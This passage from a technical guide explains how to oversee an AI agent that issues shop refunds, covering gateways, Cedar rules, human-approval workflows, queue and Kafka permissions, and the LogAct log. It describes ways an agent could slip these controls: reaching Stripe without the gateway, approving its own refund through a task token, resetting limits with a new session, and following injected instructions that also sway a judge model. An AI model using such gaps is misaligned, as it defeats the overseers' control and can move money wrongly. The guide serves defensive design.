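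Dogwood can stop the series because its rules can add up amounts over a period. InfoQ (2026) describes a problem that AWS pointed out with such rules. If three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive before any has finished, a rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero each time and allows all three. To prevent this, the rule has to add up requests instead.

The history covers only one session, and the developer decides where a session begins and ends. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) warns that a new session ID starts with an empty history. If the shop gives each chat its own session, a customer who has reached the limit can open a new chat and start again. One session per order would prevent this, as long as the shop's own code sets the ID and the agent cannot change it. In April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit checked each call separately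 and could not yet detect a harmful series of permitted calls, though Microsoft planned to add this.

All these products need testing, since a wrong rule can block legitimate refunds. AgentCore can mark a rule `LOG_ONLY` so that the gateway evaluates it without enforcing it, and Google's product has a similar dry-run mode. If a team forgets to switch enforcement on, the gateway keeps allowing requests that the rule should block. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a test in which a 2,000-dollar refund went through in log-only mode and the gateway's log did not show whether the policy would have denied it. It is safer to finish each test by sending a refund that the gateway should refuse and checking that no money moves.

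### Fixed rules or a model as judge

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same input, and anyone who can read the rule can work out the answer in advance. AWS's documentation describes a policy that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule is `amount < 500`, which denies a refund of exactly $500. A careful reader can find this mistake and fix it once, whereas a model applying a plain-English rule has to interpret "or less" again for every call.

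AWS also lets customers write rules in English, but its software translates the text into Cedar before the rule takes effect. It then checks the result for problems such as a rule that permits too much or a condition that nothing can meet. An administrator can read the translation before enforcing it. Google's engine evaluates each call directly against the English text.

Google's approach can handle cases that comparing values cannot. Pogorelec describes an agent that reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete draft forecasts. A permissions rule would allow the deletion because the agent has permission to delete drafts, but the model judging the call compares the deletion with what the user asked for and denies it. At the furniture shop, the sample Cedar rule would allow an agent's proposed 150-dollar refund even if the customer had only asked when her lamp would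 arrive, but the same check by a model could catch it.

This check works best when the user has made a specific request. Google's documentation gives the example of a user called Jordan, who tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". Almost any action could fit that instruction. The judge model bases its decision on the text it receives, so it will miss yesterday's refund for the lamp unless the conversation mentions it. An attacker who can put text into the conversation may be able to influence the judge as well as the agent.

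Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, wrote that the product's verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and recommended using its policies alongside other controls. It makes sense for the shop to put the 200-dollar limit in Cedar, where checking it uses no tokens, and to ask a model only whether the customer wanted a refund. If a call has to pass both checks, the limit applies even when the model approves a refund by mistake, though the model can still wrongly block one the customer wanted.

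### Who holds the credentials

The agent can bypass these rules if it can reach Stripe without going through the gateway. The simplest way to prevent this is to store the Stripe key where only the gateway or the refund tool behind it can use it. The harness gets a token that works only at the gateway. A script that the agent writes in its shell then has no key to send to Stripe. AWS follows this pattern by giving the gateway its own role for calling the tools, as described in *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*.

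The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance supports the separation. It forbids *token passthrough*, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it unchanged. The guidance explains that clients able to use such tokens directly with the service behind the server can bypass the server's rate limits, validation and monitoring. The service may also log the wrong source for a request.

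Keeping credentials at the gateway also makes the system fail closed without extra configuration. If the gateway goes down, refunds stop because the agent has no other way to issue them. However, the gateway becomes a valuable target, since someone who breaks into it can use every tool it holds keys for. The gateway also has to record which agent asked for each refund, because Stripe cannot identify the agent when every request uses the same key.

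An ordinary network proxy is a poor substitute for a gateway because HTTPS encrypts the traffic. The proxy can usually read the name of the destination, such as `api.stripe.com`, and measure how much data passes and when, but it can't read the path, the body or the headers, including the `Mcp-` headers. A payment lookup and a 150-dollar refund therefore look much the same. To read the full requests, the company has to install its own certificate on the agent's machine so that the proxy can decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again. The proxy can then read every password and customer record that passes through, and programs that accept only Stripe's own certificate won't connect. A gateway can read requests without this certificate because the harness addresses them to the gateway.

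The plain proxy can still block destinations. If it refuses all connections from the agent's machine to Stripe, the agent can't use even a leaked Stripe key from that machine.

### What the gateway misses

InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that companies need to enforce rules beyond the gateway, at the earliest control points they can trust. One reason is that many tool calls never cross a network. Model Context Protocol describes a local mode of MCP, *stdio*, in which the client starts the tool server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly. Those messages don't reach a gateway elsewhere, and neither do shell commands or edits to local files. AWS promises consistent enforcement for every action "through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway", but an agent can take many actions without going through it.

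A gateway only needs to receive the actions that can do serious harm. If the refund key is behind the gateway and the proxy blocks the shop's agent from reaching Stripe directly, no local command the agent runs can move money. Keeping a single key behind the gateway is much easier than getting every local tool on every developer's machine to apply the right rules.

That reply is convincing for refunds but weaker when the harm happens on the machine itself. A coding agent can delete the only copy of a file without any credentials beyond its user account. To guard against this, the company needs harness rules or a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can use. An agent that has legitimately read customer addresses can also copy them into a web request to a site the proxy allows. To guard against that, the company needs a short list of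 permitted destinations, and preferably an agent that never receives customer addresses.

### Safeguards in the receiving service

The service that carries out the action, here Stripe, is the last place to stop it. Stripe can read the current state of the payment, including refunds that staff made by hand, but it cannot read the conversation, so it cannot tell a deserved refund from a fraudulent one of the same size. Its checks normally run as part of the refund, and if a check fails, the refund fails too. The shop does not have to build these checks. It cannot add new ones to Stripe, but it can add them to its own refund tool, the program that turns an `issue_refund` call into a request to Stripe.

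*Narrow credentials* limit what a stolen or misused key can do. Stripe offers restricted keys that permit only selected kinds of operation, so the refund tool can use a key that cannot change the shop's bank details. Such a key does not limit the amount refunded. MCP also allows a tool server to show each caller only the tools that its token permits. This keeps irrelevant tools out of the model's prompt, but the server still has to check each call, because a model or an attacker can guess a tool's name.

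A *spending limit* caps the total paid out. The refund tool could stop after 2,000 dollars in a day, counting all sessions and all agents, which covers the case Dogwood misses, when a customer opens a new chat. For an agent that buys supplies, the shop could use a payment card with a monthly limit, and the card issuer would decline anything above it even if the shop's own software failed. A low limit will sometimes stop legitimate work on a busy day, so someone needs the authority to raise it.

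An *idempotency key* prevents duplicate refunds only if it is the same for every attempt at the same refund. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the July 2026 version of MCP requires the client to resend the request with a new request ID (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool that used the request ID as its idempotency key would therefore treat the retry as a new refund. The ID of the model's tool call is better, since the harness can reuse it when retrying. But the model might receive an error message and propose the refund again in a new tool call, which would have a new ID. The shop should base the key on an identifier for the event that justifies the refund, such as the return number for the broken lamp, so that the key stays the same whichever program or model starts the attempt.

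A *preview mode* reports what a request would do without doing it. Services differ in how much they check. Amazon's server-rental service, EC2, has a dry-run option that tests only whether the caller has permission. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, can run a request through its full set of checks and return the result without saving it. A preview is most valuable when the request doesn't show how much it would change, as with "delete inactive customers", which could remove 12 records or 12,000.

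The agent can skip a preview unless the service requires one. The service can enforce the requirement by saving each preview under an identifier and carrying out only changes that include that identifier. Terraform, a program for configuring cloud systems, can similarly save a plan of the intended changes and apply it later. It rejects the plan if its record of the system has changed in the meantime, which also reduces the risk of acting on an outdated check. MCP's mid-call questions allow a simpler version. The database company Supabase intends to use them to confirm queries that would delete data, according to the Model Context Protocol release announcement.

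*Delayed deletion* lets people reverse a mistake that passed every check. The service hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Amazon's service for encryption keys waits 7 to 30 days before destroying a key, because data encrypted with that key can't be recovered without it. Applications can't use the key during the wait, so someone is likely to notice the mistake while they can still cancel the deletion.

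The delay protects the data only if the agent cannot skip it. If the shop turns on versioning in S3, Amazon's file storage service, an ordinary delete request hides the file but keeps the old version. Permanently erasing that version takes a separate permission. The shop should let the agent make ordinary delete requests and reserve the permission to erase old versions for a person. The shop has to pay to store the hidden files, and it may have a legal duty to erase a customer's data by a deadline, which limits the delay.

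## Workflow engines and message queues: holding an action until it is approved

The 420-dollar refund for the broken chair is above the shop's limit, and the supervisor who must approve it may not see it until the next morning. Keeping the agent's program waiting that long is fragile. On Amazon's AgentCore Runtime, for example, a session ends after 15 minutes if the wait blocks the program's health checks, according to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. The shop needs to store the proposal outside the agent and resume the process when the supervisor answers. Workflow engines suit long waits. Message queues can also hold a proposal, but their timers are designed for workers that finish within minutes or hours.

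### Separating decisions from actions

Temporal is a workflow engine that works with agent software from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, according to Temporal's *Durable AI*. A Temporal program has two kinds of code. The *workflow* determines what happens next, such as whether a refund needs approval. An *activity* interacts with systems outside the workflow, such as by calling the model, emailing the supervisor or paying through Stripe.

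When the workflow reaches a line that calls an activity, it does not perform the action itself. It sends a command to Temporal's server, which schedules the activity and saves an event, as Temporal explains. The saved events form the workflow's *event history*. While the chair refund waits for the supervisor, its history looks roughly like this:

```
1  workflow started      complaint about a broken chair
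2  activity completed    ask_model: refund pi_5501, 42000
3  activity completed    notify_supervisor
4  timer started         24 hours
```

If the worker running the workflow crashes, another worker runs the same code from the start, which is called *replay*. When the code reaches `ask_model`, the second worker uses the stored result instead of running the activity again, according to Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK*. It therefore reaches the wait with the same information the first worker had.

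Replay requires workflow code to issue the same commands every time, so Phillip, in *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows*, tells developers to put network calls in activities instead of in the workflow. That includes calls to the model. After a crash, a second call to the model might propose a refund of 460 dollars, but replay reuses the first answer, so the supervisor still sees the 420-dollar refund.

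Her decision is sent to the running workflow as a message called a *signal*. Temporal's server writes the signal to the history before the workflow receives it, according to a reply in the forum thread *What is missing in my understanding of determinism and event History*. A crash just after she clicks "approve" therefore does not lose the approval.

### The refund from proposal to payment

In Python, the central part of the workflow could look like this, with `activity` standing in for Temporal's longer call:

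```python
proposal = await activity(ask_model, complaint)
await activity(notify_supervisor, proposal)
try:
    await workflow.wait_condition(
        lambda: self.decision is not None,
        timeout=timedelta(hours=24),
    )
except asyncio.TimeoutError:
    return "Rejected: nobody answered"
if self.decision == "APPROVED":
    await activity(pay_refund, proposal)
```

The model proposes the refund in the first line. A full version would next compare the amount with the limit and skip the wait for small refunds. AWS recommends making this decision with fixed rules. A model that has read the same hostile text as the agent could classify a dangerous action as low-risk.

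The second line notifies the supervisor. She needs more than the amount, so AWS advises storing the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences before sending the notice. The hold doesn't depend on the email, so if it never arrives, the refund stays on hold until the time limit.

At `wait_condition`, the worker hands the task back to the server and is free for other work. Phillip notes that the mechanism is the same for a wait of five seconds or five months. When a signal arrives or the time runs out, the server gives the task to a worker, which rebuilds the state and continues from the wait. Temporal's sample program *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* waits five minutes by default. This is convenient for a demonstration, but it would reject every refund that arrives outside the supervisor's working hours.

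Using one workflow per refund also avoids Temporal's limit on history size. Temporal terminates a workflow whose history reaches 51,200 events or 50 megabytes. Phillip estimates that one approval with reminders and an escalation produces 40 to 80 events. A single workflow that ran the support agent for months could reach the limit and lose any waiting approval, unless it periodically moved its state to a fresh history.

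### Callbacks in Step Functions

AWS Step Functions is a workflow engine in which the developer describes a process as a series of states. For an approval, it uses a *task token*, a random string that identifies one waiting task. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* explains that Step Functions sends the token to another program in a message, then pauses the workflow until a program returns the token by calling `SendTaskSuccess` or `SendTaskFailure`.

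The state that holds the chair refund could look like this:

```json
"Ask supervisor": {
  "Type": "Task",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:states:::sqs:sendMessage.waitForTaskToken",
  "TimeoutSeconds": 86400,
  "Parameters": {
    "QueueUrl": "...",
    "MessageBody": {
      "payment.$": "$.payment",
      "amount.$": "$.amount",
      "token.$": "$$.Task.Token"
    }
  },
  "Catch": [{"ErrorEquals": ["States.ALL"], "Next": "Refuse refund"}],
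  "Next": "Pay refund"
}
```

An approval application reads the message and shows the refund to the supervisor. If she approves it, the application calls `SendTaskSuccess` and the workflow continues to "Pay refund". If she refuses, an error occurs, or no response arrives within 24 hours, the workflow goes to "Refuse refund".

The suffix `.waitForTaskToken` creates the pause. If a developer leaves out the suffix and the token, Step Functions moves to the next step as soon as the queue accepts the message. The supervisor would still get her request, but the shop would already be paying the refund. A simple test is to submit a refund, leave the request unanswered and check that no money is paid out.

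The shop also has to control who can answer an approval request. An agent that can read the token and has permission to call `SendTaskSuccess` can approve its own refund. Tokens work only within one AWS account, but that doesn't stop an agent running in the same account. The code in Temporal's *Approval Pattern* has the sender fill in the approver's name as an ordinary field, so any program able to send the signal could enter the supervisor's name. Temporal tells developers to verify the approver's permissions before accepting a decision. AWS recommends that the approval application hold the credentials and the supervisor respond through it. The application can then take her name from her login.

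### Approving one exact action

If the supervisor approves "the refund for the chair" and the agent then raises the amount to 1,150 dollars, a loosely worded approval covers the larger payment too. The stored approval should therefore contain the tool and every argument:

```json
{
  "approval": "ap_31",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"payment": "pi_5501", "amount": 42000},
  "return_number": "R-2214",
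  "approved_by": "supervisor_07",
  "expires": "2026-12-08T12:00:00Z"
}
```

The payment worker should take its arguments from this record and never accept them from the agent a second time. The Temporal workflow above achieves this by passing the same `proposal` to the supervisor and to `pay_refund`, as long as nothing changes the proposal in between.

The details on the supervisor's screen have to come from the same record. The sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* instead sets the amount in its list of pending approvals to 0, with a comment that the real figure would come from the workflow. A developer who copied both this code and the sample screen would show every expense under the heading "$0", with the real amount only in the description below.

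A request ID prevents a decision from being applied to the wrong proposal. Temporal's sample agent ignores a decision unless the decision's ID matches the pending request, so a late click in an old email cannot approve a newer refund. This works only if every change to the action's arguments creates a new ID.

Pausing is harder when an agent writes a short program that calls several tools, because the program may have to stop partway through. Just before a call marked for approval, Cloudflare's Code Mode records the tool and its arguments and stops the program. After approval, it runs the same source code again. Completed calls return their results from a log, the approved call goes ahead, and the program continues. The model does not rewrite the program after the approval, so it has no chance to substitute another action.

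Decisions can also conflict. Temporal warns that a signal may occasionally arrive twice and that a later signal can overwrite an earlier decision. If one supervisor refuses the refund and another approves it a second later, code that keeps the latest answer will issue the refund. It would be safer to let a refusal stand and require a new request.

A supervisor who approves the same kind of refund 40 times a day may want to approve future ones in advance. AWS accepts such standing approvals for routine operations if each one covers a specific command, pattern of arguments or resource, and the company can revoke it. The shop could allow replacement lampshades up to 60 dollars. It should not allow "all refunds", because that would remove human review from a whole class of actions.

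### Expiry and unanswered requests

An approval needs one time limit on how long the request waits for an answer and another on how long the answer remains valid. If the payment worker is down for three days after the supervisor approves a payment, the facts behind her approval may have changed. The worker should therefore check both the `expires` field and those facts just before it pays.

AWS says that when nobody answers, the fallback is typically to block the operation. In Temporal's example with escalation, the workflow emails a manager, waits another 24 hours and then rejects the request. Rejection is the right default for refunds, because a customer can ask again. If silence counted as approval, a manipulated agent could get any refund through by proposing it when no supervisor was on duty.

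A few actions do more harm when they are delayed. If a lamp has caught fire in a customer's home, the agent's proposal to take that model off the website should not expire over a weekend. The shop can let the agent remove the lamp without approval, since staff can put it back on sale on Monday. That is safer than a rule that approves unanswered requests.

A small coding mistake can let an action run when nobody has responded to the approval request. In Temporal's Python SDK, `wait_condition` raises an exception when time runs out, so if the developer forgets to handle timeouts, the code stops with an error before making the payment. The TypeScript and Java versions return `false` instead, and code that ignores this value continues to the next line. Cloudflare's timeout example checks for an empty answer and stops if it finds one. Its basic example processes expense claims without this check,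 so a claim would go through even if the answer were empty.

### What a queue does with an unfinished task

In a message queue, receiving a task and finishing it are separate events. When a worker receives a message from Amazon SQS, AWS's queue service, the message stays in the queue but becomes invisible to other workers. The worker acknowledges the message by deleting it after finishing the work. If the worker crashes before deleting the message, it becomes visible again and another worker can take it. By default, a message stays invisible for 30 seconds, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*.

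This protects the shop from losing refunds when a worker fails, but SQS cannot distinguish a crashed worker from one that is waiting for a person. If the supervisor takes five minutes to answer and enough workers are free, the default setting produces this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:00:00 | Worker 1 receives the chair refund and asks the supervisor |
| 17:00:30 | The message reappears, and worker 2 receives it and asks her again |
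| 17:01:00 | Worker 3 does the same |
| 17:04:30 | Worker 10 does the same |
| 17:05:00 | The supervisor approves |

If each worker requests payment once she approves, Stripe receives ten requests. Without an idempotency key, two would succeed before Stripe's cap stopped the rest.

Workers can extend the timeout while they wait. AWS's *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS* suggests starting with a two-minute timeout and renewing it every minute. But SQS allows at most 12 hours after a worker receives a message, and extensions do not reset that limit. A refund that a worker receives at 17:30 reappears in the queue by 5:30 the next morning, before the supervisor arrives at 9:00. For longer work, AWS recommends Step Functions.

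RabbitMQ, another message queue, has no visibility timeout of this kind, but it also needs an acknowledgement. According to RabbitMQ's *Consumer Acknowledgements and Publisher Confirms*, it returns unacknowledged messages to the queue when the worker's connection or channel closes. Amazon's hosted version closes the channel by default if no acknowledgement arrives within 30 minutes, so holding a message overnight for approval fails there too.

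Most systems also limit how often a message can return to the queue. After a message has been received a set number of times, SQS moves it to a *dead-letter queue*, where developers can examine tasks that keep failing. With a limit of five, the chair refund would leave the main queue at 17:02:30, halfway through the supervisor's review, even though no one had refused it.

A dead-letter queue is a poor place to keep refunds that need attention. In a standard queue, SQS counts a message's age from when it first entered the original queue. In an example from AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS*, SQS deletes a message after three days in a dead-letter queue with a four-day retention limit, because the message had already spent one day in the original queue.

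### Separate queues for proposals and payments

The shop can avoid the timeout problem by keeping waiting refunds out of the queue altogether, and it can use permissions to make sure that the agent never skips the wait. This takes two queues:

```
agent → proposals queue → reviewing worker → execution queue → payment worker → Stripe
```

The reviewing worker takes the chair refund from the proposals queue, saves it in a database and deletes the message. This takes about a second, well within the timeout. The refund then waits in the database, or in a workflow engine, for as long as the supervisor needs. The reviewing worker puts the approved record into the execution queue only if she approves the refund.

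A worker that deletes the message before saving the refund could lose the refund if it crashes between the two steps. Saving first could create a second copy if the worker crashes before deleting the message, but the database can reject a second proposal with the same return number.

AWS's *Amazon SQS security best practices* distinguishes administrators, who control a queue's settings, from producers, who send messages, and consumers, who receive and delete them. Applied to the refund, these roles give each program only part of the path:

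| Program | Proposals queue | Execution queue | Stripe key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and harness | Send | No access | No |
| Reviewing worker | Receive and delete | Send | No |
| Payment worker | No access | Receive and delete | Yes |

The agent's permission can be very short. Adapted from an example by AWS, it reads:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "sqs:SendMessage",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:sqs:*:123456789012:refund-proposals"
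}
```

AWS refuses actions that no policy allows, so SQS rejects every message the agent tries to send to the execution queue, whatever it contains. Replacing the queue's name in the agent's policy with an asterisk would remove this protection by letting the agent write to every queue in the account. Running the agent and the reviewing worker under the same identity would also remove it, though this is tempting when one team builds both. The agent should not have administrator access either, because it could then rewrite the execution queue's policy.

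Because the reviewing worker now has most of the power, it should be a small program that accepts decisions only from the approval application. A language model that read the customer's complaint could be manipulated in the same way as the agent.

### How retries pay a refund twice

An approved refund can still go out twice. Most queues and workflow engines offer *at-least-once* delivery, so they repeat a task until they receive confirmation. SQS can also redeliver a message after a worker has deleted it. AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* explains that SQS keeps copies on several servers, and a server that is unavailable during the deletion may keep its copy.

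Workflow engines have the same problem when they make a payment. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes a worker that finishes an activity but crashes before reporting it. The event history contains no completion, so Temporal runs the activity again. Replay doesn't prevent this because it can reuse only results recorded in the history. Temporal guarantees that the workflow will observe the activity as completed exactly once, although the activity may have run several times. In the chair example, the customer could receive two refunds while the history shows only one.

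An idempotency key prevents the second payment only if it stays the same through whatever caused the retry. When an engineer moves a message back from a dead-letter queue, it gets a new message ID, according to AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS*, so a key based on that ID would allow a second payment. Temporal suggests combining the IDs of the workflow run and the activity, which stay the same across retries. But if someone starts the whole workflow again, the run ID changes. The chair's return number stays the same in both cases, provided that the shop stores it with the proposal.

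An activity can retry without limit by default, according to Temporal's *What is idempotency?*, so its retries can outlast Stripe's record of the key. Checking the payment for existing refunds before issuing a new one covers that case. The check is less reliable when two workers retry at once, because both may find no refund and issue one, but Stripe still has the key then.

SQS FIFO queues deliver messages in order and discard repeated sends, but they do not replace the key. They recognise a repeated send only within five minutes, according to AWS's *Exactly-once processing in Amazon SQS*. If a worker makes a payment and then crashes before deleting the message, the message becomes visible again, as in any other SQS queue.

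Developers can also cause repeats by putting several steps into one activity. If a single activity pays the refund, emails the customer and updates the accounts, a failure in the accounting step makes Temporal run all three again. If each step is its own activity, Temporal repeats only the accounting step.

If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the shop may prefer *at-most-once* execution. Developers can get this in Temporal by setting the maximum number of attempts to one, but the action may then never happen. One of AWS's software development kits has a similar setting, but AWS warns that it applies to each attempt separately, so developers must also turn off retries. After a failure, a person has to find out whether the customer got the money.

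### Stopping everything

At some point the shop may discover that the agent is issuing bad refunds and want to stop all of them. It could stop the payment workers, cancel the workflows or empty the queue. Each affects a different part of the path:

| Method | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the payment workers | Payments that have not started | Tasks in the queue, and requests already sent to Stripe |
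| Cancel the workflows | Later steps of each refund | Messages already in a queue, and some outside jobs |
| Empty the execution queue | Tasks that no worker has received | Tasks that workers are already carrying out |

Stopping the payment workers takes effect quickly and destroys nothing. Temporal lets developers assign activities to separate groups of workers, so the shop can stop payments while supervisors continue to refuse waiting requests. If a worker is stopped during a payment, the result may be unknown, and the task will run again when the workers restart. The idempotency key is needed here too, to prevent a duplicate payment.

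Other time limits still apply during the pause. SQS deletes messages that exceed the queue's retention period, and Temporal's timers run on its server even when every worker is off. If the shop switches off its workers for a weekend, many approval requests will have passed their deadline by Monday. These are rejected by default, so customers have to ask again, but approving them by default would release a burst of unreviewed refunds when the workers restart.

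Cancelling a workflow prevents its next step but may not stop work it has already handed to another service. When someone stops a Step Functions workflow that is waiting for a job in another service, AWS promises only a "best-effort attempt" to cancel the job. The attempt can fail if the workflow lacks permission to cancel it or the other service has an outage. A payment message that the workflow has already placed in SQS also stays there, and the payment worker will act on it unless the worker checks that the workflow is still active.

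Emptying the queue is the most destructive choice. AWS's *PurgeQueue* says that deletion takes up to 60 seconds, that workers may still receive messages during that time, and that deleted messages cannot be recovered. At 12 refunds a minute, another 12 could go out before the queue is empty, worth $5,040 at $420 each. The purge also removes legitimate refunds and may delete new messages that arrive while it runs. Emptying the queue that carries approval requests deletes the task tokens in those messages, so the workflows wait for answers that cannot come, for up to a year if the developer set no time limit.

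So the shop should stop the payment workers first, then withdraw the agent's permission to send proposals so that new ones don't pile up. With payments halted, staff have time to cancel the affected workflows, check with Stripe about any payment with an unknown result, and separate the bad refunds from the good. They should sort the refunds using the shop's database of proposals, not the execution queue. According to AWS, viewing a message in its console counts as receiving it, so looking through the queue a few times could move legitimate refunds to the dead-letter queue.

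## Event streams and shared logs: recording an action before it runs

Reading an event stream doesn't change it, so a stream is a good place to record the actions an agent proposes. In a queue, by contrast, an engineer looking for bad refunds can disturb the good ones. Engineers can also use the stream to hold back an action, if the program that carries out the action waits for an approval to appear in the stream.

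### How a stream differs from a queue

Apache Kafka is widely used open-source software for event streams. As Apache Kafka's *Introduction* explains, programs write records to a *topic*, a named stream such as `refund-proposals`. Kafka splits each topic into *partitions*, and each partition is an ordered list in which every record has a number called its *offset*. Records with the same key go to the same partition. If the furniture shop uses the order number as the key, all proposals about one order stay in sequence. Part of one partition might look like this, with amounts in cents:

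```
offset   key          record
40       order 7731   refund 9000
41       order 7745   refund 42000   (the chair)
42       order 7731   refund 2500
43       order 7802   refund 15000   (the lamp)
```

Programs that share the work of reading a topic form a *consumer group*. The payment workers would be one group and the fraud detector another. Each group has its own position in each partition (the offset of the next record to read), so a slow fraud detector doesn't delay payments.

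| | Message queue | Event stream |
|---|---|---|
| After a worker finishes | The queue deletes the message | The record stays until the topic's retention period ends |
| How the system tracks progress | An acknowledgement for each message | One offset for each partition and group |
| A second kind of reader | Competes for the same messages | Reads every record independently |
| Reading old entries again | Normally impossible | Possible by moving the position back |

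Programs that write to Kafka never wait for the programs that read from it. When the agent's harness writes a proposal, the reply can confirm only that Kafka has stored it. If the shop refuses the refund, the checking program writes that decision to another topic, which the harness has to read.

### Holding or cancelling a refund in a stream

Suppose a payment worker reads the chair refund at offset 41 and waits for the supervisor. In an ordinary consumer group, only one worker reads a partition at a time. Apache Kafka's *Class KafkaConsumer&lt;K,V&gt;* explains that a worker leaves the group if it waits too long between requests for more records. Another worker then takes over the partition from the last saved position, reads the chair refund and asks the supervisor again.

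The first worker can avoid this by pausing the partition while it continues to contact Kafka. But the lamp refund at offset 43, which needs no approval, then has to wait for the decision about the chair. Skipping ahead is risky because the saved position is a single number. If the worker pays the lamp refund, saves 44 as its position and crashes, its replacement starts at 44 and no worker ever handles the chair refund.

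A newer feature, *share groups*, lets several workers read the same partition and acknowledge each record separately, so the lamp refund doesn't have to wait for the chair refund. Apache Kafka (2026) declared share groups ready for production in version 4.2, which came out on 17 February, according to Red Hat's *Kafka Monthly Digest* (2026). But share groups have timeouts, as queues do. By default, a worker's lock on a record expires after 30 seconds unless the worker renews it, and the record can then go to another worker. Kafka also limits how many records in a partition can be locked at once, so if enough refunds are awaiting approval, they can still hold up the rest. For an overnight approval, the shop should save the refund in a database or workflow engine and let the worker move on, as it would with a queue.

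Cancelling an action is harder in a stream than in a queue. Apache Kafka's *KIP 107 Add deleteRecordsBefore API in AdminClient* describes a delete command that removes every record before a chosen offset. To remove the chair refund at offset 41, the shop would have to delete everything before 42, including the 90-dollar refund at 40, even if nobody had paid it yet. A worker that had already fetched the chair refund would still have its copy.

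The shop could instead write a cancellation to the stream, but it would land at offset 44, and a worker reading in order would pay the refund at 41 first. For a cancellation to work, the worker has to look up the refund's current status just before paying, for example in the shop's payments table.

Apache Kafka's design documentation presents rereading as a useful feature because a program can process the same records again after someone fixes a bug in it. The accounting program can recalculate the week's totals this way, but if an engineer moves the payment workers back a week, they send that week's refunds to Stripe again. Idempotency keys stop the recent repeats, but Stripe may already have removed the older keys. A program needs Read permission on both the topic and the consumer group to save a position, so the shop should not give the agent Read permission on the payment workers' topic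 or consumer group.

### A proposals topic and an approved topic

Kafka's permissions apply to topics, and they don't depend on what a record contains. Kafka can stop the agent from writing to a topic, but it cannot accept the agent's refunds below 200 dollars and reject larger ones. The shop can work around this with two topics and a checking program between them:

```
agent → refund-proposals → checking program → refunds-approved → payment worker → Stripe
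```

With the command-line tool described in Apache Kafka's *Authorization and ACLs*, the main permissions would look like this (the server's address is left out):

```
kafka-acls.sh --add --allow-principal User:agent   --operation Write --topic refund-proposals
kafka-acls.sh --add --allow-principal User:checker --operation Read  --topic refund-proposals
kafka-acls.sh --add --allow-principal User:checker --operation Write --topic refunds-approved
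kafka-acls.sh --add --allow-principal User:worker  --operation Read  --topic refunds-approved
```

The checker and the worker also need permission to use their consumer groups. Only the worker holds the Stripe key. By default, Kafka denies any operation that no rule allows, so the agent cannot write a refund to the approved topic.

Two shortcuts would undo this. The setting `allow.everyone.if.no.acl.found=true` opens every topic that has no rules of its own, so the agent could write to `refunds-approved-v2` if a developer created it and forgot to add rules. Kafka also accepts rules that apply to every topic with a given prefix, and a rule that let the agent write to topics starting with `refund` would cover both topics.

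The design resembles the pair of queues for proposals and payments, but the log keeps the proposals after they are checked. The shop can therefore test a stricter rule by running a second checker over last month's proposals and counting how many legitimate refunds the rule would have blocked. The second checker has its own consumer group and no permission to write to the approved topic, so no money moves during the test.

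A fraud detector can also read the proposals as they arrive, but it can stop a refund only if the checker waits for its result.

### What "exactly once" covers

Kafka can guarantee that the checker turns each proposal into exactly one decision. The checker puts its new read position and the approved record into one *transaction*, so both take effect or neither does. If the checker crashes halfway, Kafka aborts the transaction and the checker processes the proposal again after restarting.

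The payment worker has to be set to `read_committed` so that it receives only approvals from committed transactions. Apache Kafka's documentation gives `read_uncommitted` as the default for readers. With that setting, the worker would also receive records from aborted transactions and could pay a refund based on an approval that never took effect.

The guarantee doesn't cover the worker's call to Stripe, because the payment is outside Kafka's transaction. As with a queue, a crash can make the worker repeat the payment, or skip it if the worker saves its position before paying. According to Apache Kafka's documentation, exactly-once delivery to other systems "generally requires cooperation with such systems". With the shop's own database, the worker can save its position and the result in the same transaction. Stripe has no place to store a Kafka position, so the payment still needs an idempotency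 key.

Kafka also uses sequence numbers to discard duplicates when a program resends a record after a network error. This doesn't catch a refund that the model proposes again in a second tool call, because the harness writes it as a new record with a new number.

### LogAct: a log that the agent has to wait for

Databases have long used *write-ahead logging*, in which they describe each transaction in a log before changing the stored data. After a crash, the database reads the log and either completes or undoes any unfinished transactions. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), a design that Meta published in April, applies this idea to agents and adds a vote after an action is recorded and before it runs.

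Each LogAct agent has its own shared log, and the parts of the agent communicate through it. Every entry has a type, such as "intention" (a proposed action) or "vote", and permissions apply to types. LogAct can therefore keep proposals, votes and results in a single sequence and still control who writes each of them. Kafka would need separate topics to set permissions by type.

| Part | What it does | Main entries it reads | Entries it writes |
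|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Asks the model what to do next | Messages, results, aborts | Model output, intentions |
| Voters | Check each proposed action | Intentions | Votes |
| Decider | Counts the votes | Votes | Commits, aborts |
| Executor | Carries out approved actions | Commits | Results |

The refund for the broken lamp could produce this log:

```
0  message     "The shade on my lamp arrived cracked"
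1  output      the model's answer
2  intention   issue_refund(pi_5620, 15000)
3  vote        rule-based voter: approve
4  commit      entry 2
5  result      refund made
```

The Executor waits for a commit, so it doesn't call Stripe until entry 4 exists. If the voter had rejected the refund, the Decider would have written an abort. The Driver would then have passed the abort to the model, which could propose a different action.

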